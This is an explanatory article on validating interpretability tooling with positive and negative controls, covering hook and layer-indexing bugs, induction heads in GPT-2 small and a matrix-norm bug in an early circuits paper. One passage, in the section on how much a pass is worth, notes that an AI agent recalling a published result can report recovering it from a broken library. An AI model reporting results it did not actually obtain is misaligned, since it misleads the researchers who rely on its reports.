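# Using Known Published Effects as Positive Controls for Interpretability Tooling

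## What a positive control tests in an interpretability library

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Most researchers in the field use a software library that loads a model, records the vectors it produces along the way (its activations), changes them, and computes scores from them. TransformerLens, a leading example, loads more than 9,000 open language models and lets users store, edit, remove or replace any internal activation as the model runs. A common way to test a new library is to check whether it reproduces a published explanation of a model's behaviour. This is a positive control, a test on a case where researchers already know that the right answer is present, so a working tool must find it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for tracing which parts of a model carry out a task, includes a positive control among its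 seven validation studies.

Interpretability libraries need positive controls because their bugs often don't cause a crash. For example, the Transformers package from Hugging Face, the usual source of open models, can return a model's internal states as a list. According to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*, the list contains one tensor (an array of numbers) for the initial embeddings and one for the output of each layer, all of the same shape. Entry 0 is the embeddings, so entry 5 is the output of the fifth layer, but a tool that counts layers from zero labels that layer 4. A programmer who confuses the two conventions reads the wrong layer but gets a tensor of the right shape, so the rest of the code still runs. The resulting graph shows a concept emerging one layer early or late, and a reader with no independent expectation of where it should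 emerge can usually find an explanation.

It is easy to make the same mistake with token positions. According to a comment in the source listing TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the library adds a start token to the beginning of every prompt by default, and off-by-one position errors usually come from using this default on a fragment of a longer prompt.

Version 4.54 of the Transformers package changed the output of Qwen and Llama layers from a tuple, whose first item was the activation tensor, to the tensor itself. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took item 0 of the output to get the activations for a whole batch of prompts would now get only those for the first prompt. Whenever Dumas' own library loads a model, it tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention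 weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping a layer preserves causality. These tests caught the change on the first day. However, Dumas describes them as sanity checks, and a hook on the wrong layer would pass at least three of the four.

### Transformers, hooks and interventions

A wrong activation can pass for the right one partly because of how data moves through a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector called an embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors and adds its output to them, so at any depth they are the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this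 running sum the residual stream. It has the same width throughout, and its values after layers 5 and 6 differ only by what layer 6 added. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. A concept that is readable at one depth is therefore often readable at the next, so reading from a layer one off from the intended one may weaken a result without destroying it.

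Attention heads in each layer move information between tokens by reading from the stream at some positions and writing to it at another. In GPT-style models, a head can read only from the current token and earlier ones, and the weights it places on them form its attention pattern. The other part of the layer, the MLP, processes each token separately. Many published results are based on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

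To reach any of these parts, a library attaches a hook, a function that runs after a chosen part of the model has computed its output. Most of these libraries are built on PyTorch, whose documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* says that the hook receives the output and returns either nothing or a modified output that replaces the original. If a hook builds a replacement tensor but the programmer forgets the final return statement, the hook returns nothing and PyTorch keeps the original output. The experiment then appears to show that changing this component has no effect on the model, when the component's output was never changed.

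Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. The paper describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

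Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about a building's location, so any shift in the answer is related to the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the landmark matters.

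### Positive and negative controls

A negative control, the counterpart of a positive control, is a test on a case where researchers know the effect is absent, so a working tool must find nothing. The first COVID-19 test kit from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why laboratories run both. The kit used PCR, which copies a target stretch of genetic material until a fluorescent signal reveals it, to detect three stretches of a coronavirus gene, N1, N2 and N3. Its positive control contained all three. The negative control in such a test is usually purified water, according to the review *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, and any signal from it makes the entire set of results suspect.

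The CDC began shipping coronavirus test kits in February 2020, and within days state laboratories reported signals from wells with no viral material. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) later re-ran the kit in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*. The N3 component amplified its target in the positive control, so it would have passed on that test alone. But it also gave a signal in 97% of the wells that held no template, because the N3 probe and one of its primers could bind to each other and set off the reaction.

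In interpretability, an untrained network can serve as a negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, reports such a test on a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, still predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. This can happen without a bug, because a random network scrambles its input words without erasing them, and a probe can use the information that remains. Anyone who ran the probe only on the trained model could easily have attributed all of its accuracy to training.

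### Code, method and finding

When a new library recovers a published result, the recovery supports three claims to very different degrees: that the code computes what it is meant to, that the method measures what people say it measures, and that the next, unpublished finding from the same tool will be true.

A positive control most directly tests the code. For the known answer to appear, the loading, hooks, layer numbering and score all had to work, at least roughly. But the control tests only the routines that ran. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how circuit analyses change under different defensible choices, found that one of the seven discovery objectives its library offers does not run on the library's own standard task. A routine that runs but gives wrong results would be harder to notice.

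An interpretability method can mislead even when its code is correct. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives an example in which patching head B changes the model's score by +0.5. This doesn't establish that B would still contribute +0.5 if an earlier head A, which feeds into B, had also changed. Summarise the two heads' outputs as single numbers a and b, let a₀ be A's normal value, and suppose B responds to A linearly, with b = ma + c. Patching A keeps b on that line, and patching B leaves a at a₀, so the product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero in both cases. One can therefore add any multiple of this product to a theory of how the heads produce the score without changing its predictions for experiments that patch one head at a time. The resulting theories differ only when A has changed and b is off the line, so even a library with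 no bugs would return the same single-head patching results whichever theory were true.

Kadu and colleagues ran the missing interventions for one connection in GPT-2 small, in what they call an exploratory test. B's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the usual assumption caused little error there, which single-head patching could not have established.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simpler failure. Suppose component C responds only when A and B are both active. Restoring only A or only B in a corrupted run then changes nothing, so the experiment finds C but misses the two components that feed into it. The same procedure would succeed on a known effect that lacks this structure.

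Passing controls does not establish that a new finding is true. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a common way of interpreting sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The procedure labels each dictionary entry, or latent, with the next token most over-represented where the latent is active, and accepts the label if the over-representation exceeds a factor of four. It rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless candidates used as negative controls. The researchers then removed accepted latents from the model one at a time and checked whether predictions of the labelled token suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of the latents that could be evaluated, against 0.5% of matched controls. The labels therefore carried real information, but more than half of those evaluated lacked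 causal support. Part of that shortfall may come from the removal test, which can miss real effects.

### How much a pass is worth

For the code, the value of a pass comes down to a comparison between correct code and code with one particular bug. Bayes' rule gives:

**odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the code is correct) ÷ P(pass if it has the bug)**

The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. It is large only when the bug would probably have made the check fail.

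In an example with invented numbers, a developer initially thinks the code is four times as likely to be correct as to have a bug that makes a hook read the wrong layer. That is odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the code is correct. Correct code recovers the known effect 95% of the time and fails the other 5% because of unlucky samples or a badly chosen threshold. Code with the bug still passes 10% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, which raises them to 38 to 1, or about 97%.

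The bug could instead be in a gradient routine, which computes how sensitive the output is to each activation. The check never calls that routine, so the faulty library also passes 95% of the time. The factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the developer learns nothing about the gradients.

A real library could have either fault. If the developer's doubt is split evenly between them, the starting weights are 4 for correct code, 0.5 for the layer bug and 0.5 for the gradient bug. After a pass, the weights become 3.8, 0.05 and 0.475, so the odds in favour of correct code are about 7.2 to 1, and nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the gradient routine. More known effects of the same sort can bring the odds closer to 8 to 1 but not above it. To raise them further, the developer has to run something that uses gradients. Untested code is not rare. According to the coverage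 listing for TransformerLens, its automated tests execute 66% of the library's main source file, and reproducing a single known effect presumably runs much less.

A failed check would change the developer's confidence in the code more than a pass would, at least for the layer bug. Correct code fails 5% of the time and the faulty code fails 90% of the time, so a failure is 18 times as likely with the faulty code. A failure would therefore lower the odds that the code is correct from 4:1 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

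The probability of passing with a bug also depends on who runs the check. Someone who knows which heads should appear can keep adjusting prompts and thresholds until they do. If that raises the layer bug's chance of passing from 10% to 50%, the factor drops from 9.5 to 1.9. An AI agent that remembers the published result can also report recovering it when the library is broken. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that redid six published circuit analyses. Its explanations looked competitive with those of human experts, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results and could infer others from superficial cues.

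The same arithmetic applies to the CDC kit. Its faulty N3 component still gave a signal in the positive control, so that control had a factor near 1. In wells without template, an earlier batch of the reagents gave a false signal at most 2% of the time, while the shipped kit gave one 97% of the time. A single such well with no signal would have favoured the good batch by roughly 0.98 to 0.03, or 33 to 1.

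### Why induction heads and linear directions

A convenient known effect takes little compute to measure, is present in many models and is hard to produce by accident. Induction heads nearly meet all three criteria. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so if B once came after A, the head raises the probability of B when A returns. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where no familiar phrase or grammar can help the model. They studied 34 transformers and found that the heads form early in training at every size, provided the model has more than one layer. A developer can therefore expect them in almost any transformer with more than one layer, and can score them from attention patterns alone. One-layer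 models are a natural negative control because the mechanism needs a head in one layer to feed a head in a later one. Developers probably also choose induction heads out of habit, since the introductory tutorial that TransformerLens recommends uses them to teach the library.

A linear direction, a vector in activation space along which a model represents a concept, is even easier to compute. The usual method is to record activations on prompts with and without the concept, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, obtains a refusal direction this way from cases where a model refuses a request and cases where it complies. Researchers have reported such directions for many concepts and models, so a developer has many published results to try to reproduce. But two groups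 of prompts almost never have identical averages, so the subtraction nearly always yields some direction, and a recovery has to show that this direction does something an arbitrary one would not.

Reblitz-Richardson's positive control failed on OLMo-3, an open model. The test measured how strongly a direction lies within a subspace built from moral concepts, at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. Moral directions, the positive control, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set using random directions. A new direction with a low score would have looked unrelated to morality, even though the test could not detect the moral directions themselves at that token.

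## Finding the induction heads of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Researchers label each one by its layer and its position in that layer, counting both from zero, so head 5.1 is the second head in the sixth layer. To use induction heads as a positive control, a developer scores all 144 heads and checks whether the ones identified in earlier work score highest.

### How the two heads work together

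For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

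TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* illustrates induction with a news article about Michael Jordan. Once the full name has appeared, two heads in different layers lead the model to predict "Jordan" the next time it reads "Michael":

1. At "Jordan", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "Michael" to the residual stream. The vector at "Jordan" now carries both the token itself and the token before it.
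2. At the second "Michael", the induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys carrying "preceded by Michael". It therefore attends to "Jordan".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Jordan" into the stream at the second "Michael", which raises the probability of "Jordan" as the next token.

The previous-token head is necessary because nothing about the token "Jordan" would match a query for "Michael". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. They were studying the circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, which also includes induction heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one of the pairs, in which previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5.

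### The prefix-matching score

The standard test takes N random tokens, repeats them once, and runs the model on all 2N. The TransformerLens notebook uses 50 tokens per copy. GPT-2 small predicts the first copy very poorly, as expected for random tokens, and becomes very good at the halfway point, where the second copy starts.

The prefix-matching score measures how much of a head's attention goes where induction requires. Number the positions from 0, so that the first copy occupies positions 0 to N−1 and the second copy N to 2N−1. Take a query position q in the second copy. The same token occurred N places earlier, at q−N, and the token that followed it is at q−N+1. An induction head at q should attend to that position. Writing A[q, k] for the attention that a head pays from position q to position k, the score is

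**score = average of A[q, q−N+1] over q = N, …, 2N−2**

The average leaves out the last position, 2N−1, because its target would be position N, which is in the second copy.

For the tokens "lamp river seven cloud", N is 4 and the input is "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven cloud". For each position in the second copy, the table lists the target and the position of the same token in the first copy.

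| Query position q | Token at q | Token after the earlier copy (q−N+1) | Earlier copy itself (q−N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | lamp | 1, river | 0, lamp |
| 5 | river | 2, seven | 1, river |
| 6 | seven | 3, cloud | 2, seven |
| 7 | cloud | not scored | 3, cloud |

A head that puts weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on positions 1, 2 and 3 scores 0.8. That leaves at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the earlier copies, an average of at most 0.2. With 32 tokens per copy, a head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.02.

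Other heads, called duplicate-token heads, attend to the earlier copy itself. In code, the two patterns differ only by a "+1" in the attended position. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) screens every head for six attention patterns and treats induction and duplicate-token attention as separate classes.

Boundary errors are easy to make here. The TransformerLens notebook averages attention 49 places back, the right distance for a repeated sequence of 50 tokens. In the 100-by-100 attention pattern, that diagonal has 51 entries, 50 for the tokens in the second copy and one for the last token of the first copy, which has no earlier occurrence to match. A comment in the code wrongly describes the diagonal as covering only the second copy, but the error is harmless because the extra entry can change a head's score by at most 1/51, or about 0.02.

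### A wrong formula with the right answer

The engineer Dhruv Patel made a more serious version of this mistake in mech-interp-starter, a small library for reproducing the induction-head result on GPT-2 small. By Patel's own account, the first version's README said the library had recovered all five of the model's published induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). Patel reports realising two hours after the release that the code measured attention to q−N instead of q−N+1, so it was scoring duplicate-token heads.

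The library's tests passed, but Patel had written them to the same wrong specification as the code, so passing them did not show that the code was correct.

Patel found the error while writing documentation for the second version. The draft included an example in which the head at position N+1 has just seen the first token of the sequence and should attend to position 1. The code also gave position 1, but for a different reason. In the four-token example, position N+1 is position 5, and row 5 of the attention pattern shows where the token already at that position attends. That token is "river", and position 1 holds its earlier copy. The draft had treated position 5 as the point where the model has read "lamp" and must predict "river", in which case the head should attend to position 1 because it holds the token after the first "lamp". Patel checked the definition by Olsson and colleagues,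 corrected the formula, and added a test that feeds in attention concentrated on q−N and requires a score of zero.

Documentation helps only if someone compares it with the code. In the TransformerLens notebook, the text of an ablation example describes removing head 7 of layer 0, but the code removes head 8. The code runs without errors, and the loss rises from 3.999 to 4.117, which would be believable for either head.

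With the right formula, averaged over ten trials of 32 tokens per copy, the five published heads took the top five places:

| Rank | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 7.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 0.55 |

Patel's account doesn't include the ranking from the first version, so it remains unclear whether the wrong formula put these heads near the top or the README's claim had some other origin. The corrected scores do limit what the wrong formula could have produced. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, head 5.5 had at most about 0.07 left for the earlier copies, and head 7.2 at most about 0.19. Scores that low could still reach the top ten if few other heads attend to duplicates, but they are too low for strong induction heads. A check that required each published head to score above, say, 0.5 would therefore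 have failed at once, while counting how many of the five appear in the top ten ignores how low the scores are.

### Removing the heads

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but a head can attend to the right place without affecting the prediction. Patel therefore set the output of the five induction heads to zero, and the loss on the second copy rose from 0.71 to 5.31. Zeroing five other heads (8.0, 8.3, 9.0, 9.2 and 11.0) raised it only to 0.91, so zeroing the induction heads increased the loss by about 23 times as much.

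Patel had earlier used heads from layers 0 to 2 as the comparison. Removing them increased the loss by 553%, nearly as much as removing the induction heads (643%). Early heads are a bad comparison because later heads depend on them. Layer 2 contains head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads that supply the induction heads' keys, and every later layer uses the output of the first three. Relying on this comparison alone could make the induction heads look no more important than other heads.

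The later heads that Patel settled on have the opposite weakness. Most of the computation is over by layer 8, so removing a head there can do less damage. Xu's procedure avoids both problems by choosing comparison heads at random from the same layers as the suspected circuit, with the same number from each. It also removes all the heads in those layers to get an upper bound. For Patel's five, a matched set would have two heads from layer 5, one from layer 6 and two from layer 7. There would probably still be a gap with that set, but it might not be 23 times.

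Some copying seems to have survived the removal of the five heads, although Patel writes that in-context learning collapses entirely. A loss of 0.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 49% for the correct token, and 5.31 to about 0.5%. If Patel drew the random tokens from GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000, a model that ignored the repetition could do no better than about 0.002% on average. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 have prefix-matching scores around 0.5 and may account for the remaining copying.

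### Where the list of five comes from

The expected answer for a positive control must come from a source other than the tool being tested. Patel credits the five heads to several posts on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability research site, but doesn't say which posts. Other sources list only some of the heads. The TransformerLens notebook lists 5.5, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) lists 5.1 and 5.5, crediting Wang and colleagues.

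The full list plausibly comes from *Induction Mosaic*, a page by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with heatmaps of induction scores for about 40 open models. If the five became the standard answer because people read the brightest squares off the GPT-2 small heatmap, recovering them shows that two programs give matching induction scores. This is a good test of code, but it adds nothing to the evidence that these heads perform induction.

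Some evidence for the list doesn't depend on the score. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small and inspected the ten latents most closely associated with each head. The person labelling the latents mostly didn't know which heads earlier research had identified. They recovered two of the three induction heads then known in layers 5 and 6. All ten latents for head 6.9 responded to induction, and head 7.2 looked like a non-standard induction head.

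The list of five heads applies to only one set of weights. Xu trained a small transformer six times with different random seeds, and all six copies learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, each with different heads. Xu's panel also includes a model called "GPT-2 124M", which has GPT-2 small's architecture but was trained on a different dataset, so the five heads would be the wrong answer for it. A developer who loads such a model by mistake should therefore fail the check, which helps them catch the error.

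### The odds of a lucky match

If a library ranked the 144 heads at random, the first published head would land in the top ten with probability 10/144. Given that it did, nine places would remain among 143 heads for the second, and so on:

**10/144 × 9/143 × 8/142 × 7/141 × 6/140 ≈ 1 in 1.9 million**

For all five to fill the top five places, as they did in Patel's corrected run, the odds are about 1 in 481 million.

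These figures rule out a library that scrambles its heads. They also suggest why simple labelling errors would be easy to notice. If Patel's corrected code had labelled every layer one too high or one too low, none of the five published heads would have appeared in its top ten. If the head numbers had been off by one, at most one of the five would have appeared. This makes the check much more sensitive to labelling errors than reading a concept from the residual stream, where the neighbouring layer often gives nearly the same result.

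However, 1 in 1.9 million isn't the probability that a faulty library passes, because few bugs behave like a random shuffle. The score uses only attention patterns, which heads compute from queries and keys. If the model runs correctly but the library gives users a transposed copy of the value or output matrices, the ranking stays the same even though every analysis based on those matrices is wrong. The composition scores in the first induction-head paper, for instance, contained an error that attention patterns could not have revealed. If the model itself also ran with the faulty matrices, the check would probably fail, because head 4.11 uses them to pass information to head 5.5.

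The test can also miss errors of scale, because multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change their order. It doesn't use gradients, so it can't catch errors in them. None of the five heads is later than layer 7, so a fault in the last four layers could leave all five scores intact. Comparing the library's final outputs with the original model's would check those layers. Patel's ablation also covers some of what the test misses, since removing the wrong slice of a layer's output would probably not have raised the loss as much.

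### How well established the effect is

The attention pattern is about as well established as any finding in the field. Olsson and colleagues studied it in 34 transformers. Xu later found a group of three to six induction heads in every model tested on induction, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters, and removing the group destroyed most of the model's ability to complete repeated pairs. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for another interpretability library, looks for the same pattern in a Google model.

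The prompt still matters because Gemma tends to handle random tokens poorly. The Penzai tutorial instead uses a string of 20 random digits, repeated once. Accuracy reaches 80 to 100% only after the first four digits of the repeat, probably because most digits occur more than once in the string, so matching one digit often doesn't determine the next.

Kissane and colleagues found a related difference between two of GPT-2 small's five induction heads. When only one token before the target matched, head 5.5 had an induction score of 0.7. Head 5.1 scored under 0.3, but rose above 0.7 when the matching stretch was longer. On real text, they replaced one earlier token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

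Repeating a whole sequence gives nearly every position a long matching stretch, which favours head 5.1. Xu's prompts instead contain a single repeated token surrounded by random filler. A developer who ran GPT-2 small on such prompts could find head 5.1 missing from the top of the ranking even with correct code.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text. They called their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large ones. Later work has weakened the case. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that the emergence of induction circuits is less closely linked to that of more abstract in-context learning than researchers had assumed. In other experiments, removing induction heads damaged in-context learning less than removing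 function vector heads did. The positive control doesn't depend on Olsson and colleagues' proposal, because it needs only the copying of repeated tokens.

The two-head explanation is popular but incomplete. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing the activations that should not matter under it with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. Researchers applied the method to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, on tokens where induction is especially useful. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers measured how much of that difference each explanation recovered.

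The simple account consists of three claims about the induction head's inputs, which the researchers tested separately and together. Assuming that the head's values depend only on the token at that position recovered 90% of the loss. Assuming that its keys depend only on the previous-token head recovered 79%, and assuming that its queries depend only on the current token recovered 51%. All three assumptions together recovered 35%, roughly what some researchers who wrote the induction heads paper had guessed when asked.

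The researchers then relaxed the account. Letting the induction heads use the average effect of every first-layer head raised the recovered share to 62%. Letting keys and queries draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to all earlier copies of the current token, and running these heads and the previous-token head without restriction raised it to 91%. A more specific version, which treated the heads that attend to earlier copies as if they attended only to the current token, still recovered 86%.

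Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied what appears to be the same model in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* and got lower figures, 28.2% for the simple account and 73.5% for their most refined one. Their measure is harsher because it counts the change in loss on every token, whereas an average over tokens lets improvements on some cancel damage on others. They also found that one of the two induction heads has a second function, which they call parroting. It makes any token that has already appeared more likely to appear again, whatever came before it.

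The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so it doesn't depend on these details. But the details matter when a developer uses induction to test a tool that traces connections between heads. On GPT-2 small, a tool that attributed the whole effect to the textbook route through the previous-token head would be wrong.

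## A matrix-library bug in the first induction head paper

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that introduced induction heads, included a diagram that its authors later corrected. They had drawn it with their own library for fast matrix arithmetic, which computed the wrong quantity for certain products. The diagram gave little reason to suspect an error, because the heads that stood out really were the previous-token head and the induction heads.

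### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues were studying a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A second-layer head can use what a first-layer head wrote to the residual stream to compute its queries, keys or values, which the paper calls Q-, K- and V-composition. Induction needs K-composition because the previous-token head has to change the keys that the induction head searches. The authors wanted the diagram to show how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head wrote.

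They computed this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Call the second head's query and key matrices Q₂ and K₂, and the first head's value and output matrices V₁ and O₁. The product O₁V₁ describes what the first head moves, and Q₂ᵀK₂ (ᵀ marks a transpose) determines where the second head attends. The score for K-composition is

**‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ ÷ (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ × ‖O₁V₁‖)**

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first head writes only in directions that don't affect the second head's keys, K₂O₁ is zero and so is the score. The forum post *Formalizing composition* explains that dividing by the two norms keeps the score between 0 and 1. For Q-composition, Q₂ and K₂ swap places, and for V-composition, the second head's O₂V₂ replaces Q₂ᵀK₂. By default, the authors also subtracted the average score of random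 matrices of the same shapes.

In the published diagram, only K-composition stood out, and only with one first-layer head. The authors concluded that most heads in the model took no part in substantial composition. They described these heads as a collection of skip-trigrams, rules that use the current token and one earlier token to predict the next. They called the remaining question, what the K-composition was for, a fairly narrow mystery, and found that it was for induction.

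### The shortcut

The models in the paper typically have a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional attention heads. The product in the numerator is therefore a 768-by-768 matrix with rank at most 64. Other calculations in the paper expand such products over the whole vocabulary, giving matrices of about 50,000 by 50,000. To avoid building these, the library stored each product as a chain of smaller factors and used algebraic identities to compute the answer from them.

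If A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide, then AB is huge and BA is small, but the two have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same eigenvalues apart from extra zeros. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change. A source code comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) gives a short proof. If BAv = kv, then AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue k. A program can therefore find the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 AB from a 64-by-64 BA.

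The Frobenius norm has no such property. It depends on the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors even when it also turns them. Two small matrices are enough to show the difference:

**A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]  B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]**

| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] |
| Trace | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 0 | 1 |

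BA maps the second coordinate direction to the first and the first to zero. Its norm is 1, but both its eigenvalues are zero because it doesn't stretch any vector along that vector's own direction. AB is the zero matrix. A programmer who tested the reordering only on traces and eigenvalues would find no difference here.

The library applied the reordering to the norm anyway. It should have computed ‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖, but it moved either the first factor to the end, giving ‖K₂O₁V₁Q₂ᵀ‖, or the last factor to the front, giving ‖V₁Q₂ᵀK₂O₁‖. Elhage and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the routine may have applied the eigenvalue identity to singular values. A norm is a single number whatever the size of the matrix, so the reordering could not cause a shape error that would stop the program.

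A correct shortcut was available. The squared norm of AB equals the trace of BᵀAᵀAB, and a trace does allow the last factor to move to the front, so

**‖AB‖² = trace(AᵀA × BBᵀ)**

Both AᵀA and BBᵀ are only 64 by 64. In the two-by-two example, their product is correctly zero. TransformerLens uses another safe method, in which its class for factored matrices takes eigenvalues from BA but computes the norm from the singular values of AB, which it gets by decomposing A and B separately.

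### Why the wrong score favoured induction heads

The effect of the bug is easiest to see in an imaginary model whose heads work with one number instead of 64. Each weight matrix is then a single direction in the residual stream. The second head's query reads direction q and its key reads direction k, while the first head reads direction v and writes direction o. The correct score simplifies to the overlap between what the first head writes and what the second head's key reads:

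**correct score = |cos(k, o)|**

If the library got the denominator right, the faulty routine gives

**faulty score = |cos(k, o)| × |cos(q, v)|**

The extra factor is the overlap between what the second head's query reads and what the first head reads. This overlap should be large for an induction head and its previous-token head. In the Michael Jordan example, the induction head's query and the previous-token head both read the token "Michael", probably from much the same part of the residual stream.

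Other kinds of composition need not have this property. For example, a second-layer head might attend from a comma to any word that follows a verb. A first-layer head would have to record at each position whether the previous word was a verb, and the second head's keys would have to use that information. But the query would depend on the comma, which has nothing to do with verbs. Suppose the first head's output overlaps with the keys by 0.9 in both cases, and the query overlap is 0.9 for induction and 0.1 for the comma head. The correct score is 0.9 for both pairs. The faulty score is 0.81 for induction and 0.09 for the comma head, so the comma head almost disappears from the diagram.

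With 64 dimensions the two overlaps separate less cleanly, but Elhage and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They say the faulty quantity responded very strongly to the connection that induction requires and filtered out other composition. They add that the library had implicitly computed something quite interesting, and the quantity might make a reasonable detector for induction circuits. But as a general map of which heads feed into which, it made the model look simpler than it was.

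### The correction

The authors later added a correction with both versions of the diagram. They report that the bug affected no other figure and that K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

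Christopher Olah, who led the project and wrote the faulty library, discussed the error in a forum exchange before the correction appeared. He wrote that the team had "misunderstood the induction heads we were studying" in the two-layer models, but that this did not reflect the team's general understanding of induction heads. The team had picked the model because it seemed to be the simplest available example of composition, and never meant it to be representative.

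The original text supports the second part of that defence. It describes K-composition with a previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head, and says that other two-layer models develop a head that looks slightly further back, presumably so that some induction heads can match longer stretches. The corrected diagram shows that the paper's example was probably one of these more complicated models. There may also have been a selection effect. If the team used the faulty score to look for a simple model, they would have favoured models in which the score hid the other composition.

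Two other results in the paper didn't depend on the faulty norm. The authors had tested whether the induction heads match and copy tokens by checking that the eigenvalues of the relevant matrix products were mostly positive, and all the induction heads passed. The reordering is valid for eigenvalues. A large norm also could not have produced this result by itself, because multiplying a matrix by −1 reverses the sign of every eigenvalue and leaves the norm unchanged.

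The other result was an ablation. The authors ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen, each time feeding in saved head outputs to cut off longer chains of V-composition. Removing those chains made little difference. This was a useful second check on V-composition, but as the authors say, it did not test Q- or K-composition, so it could not have exposed a missing connection to the keys.

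*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports causal scrubbing experiments on another two-layer model. Letting keys and queries use the last three tokens helped there too, which agrees with the corrected results. The experiments didn't use norms of weight products, so the bug could not have affected them.

### Which check would have caught it

Elhage and colleagues don't say how they found the bug, so we can only infer which test would have exposed it. Finding induction heads would have been a poor positive control, because the prefix-matching score never calls the norm routine. Checking whether the composition scores link the previous-token head to the induction heads would have been more relevant, but the faulty library would have passed that test too, because the quantity it computed by mistake revealed that link.

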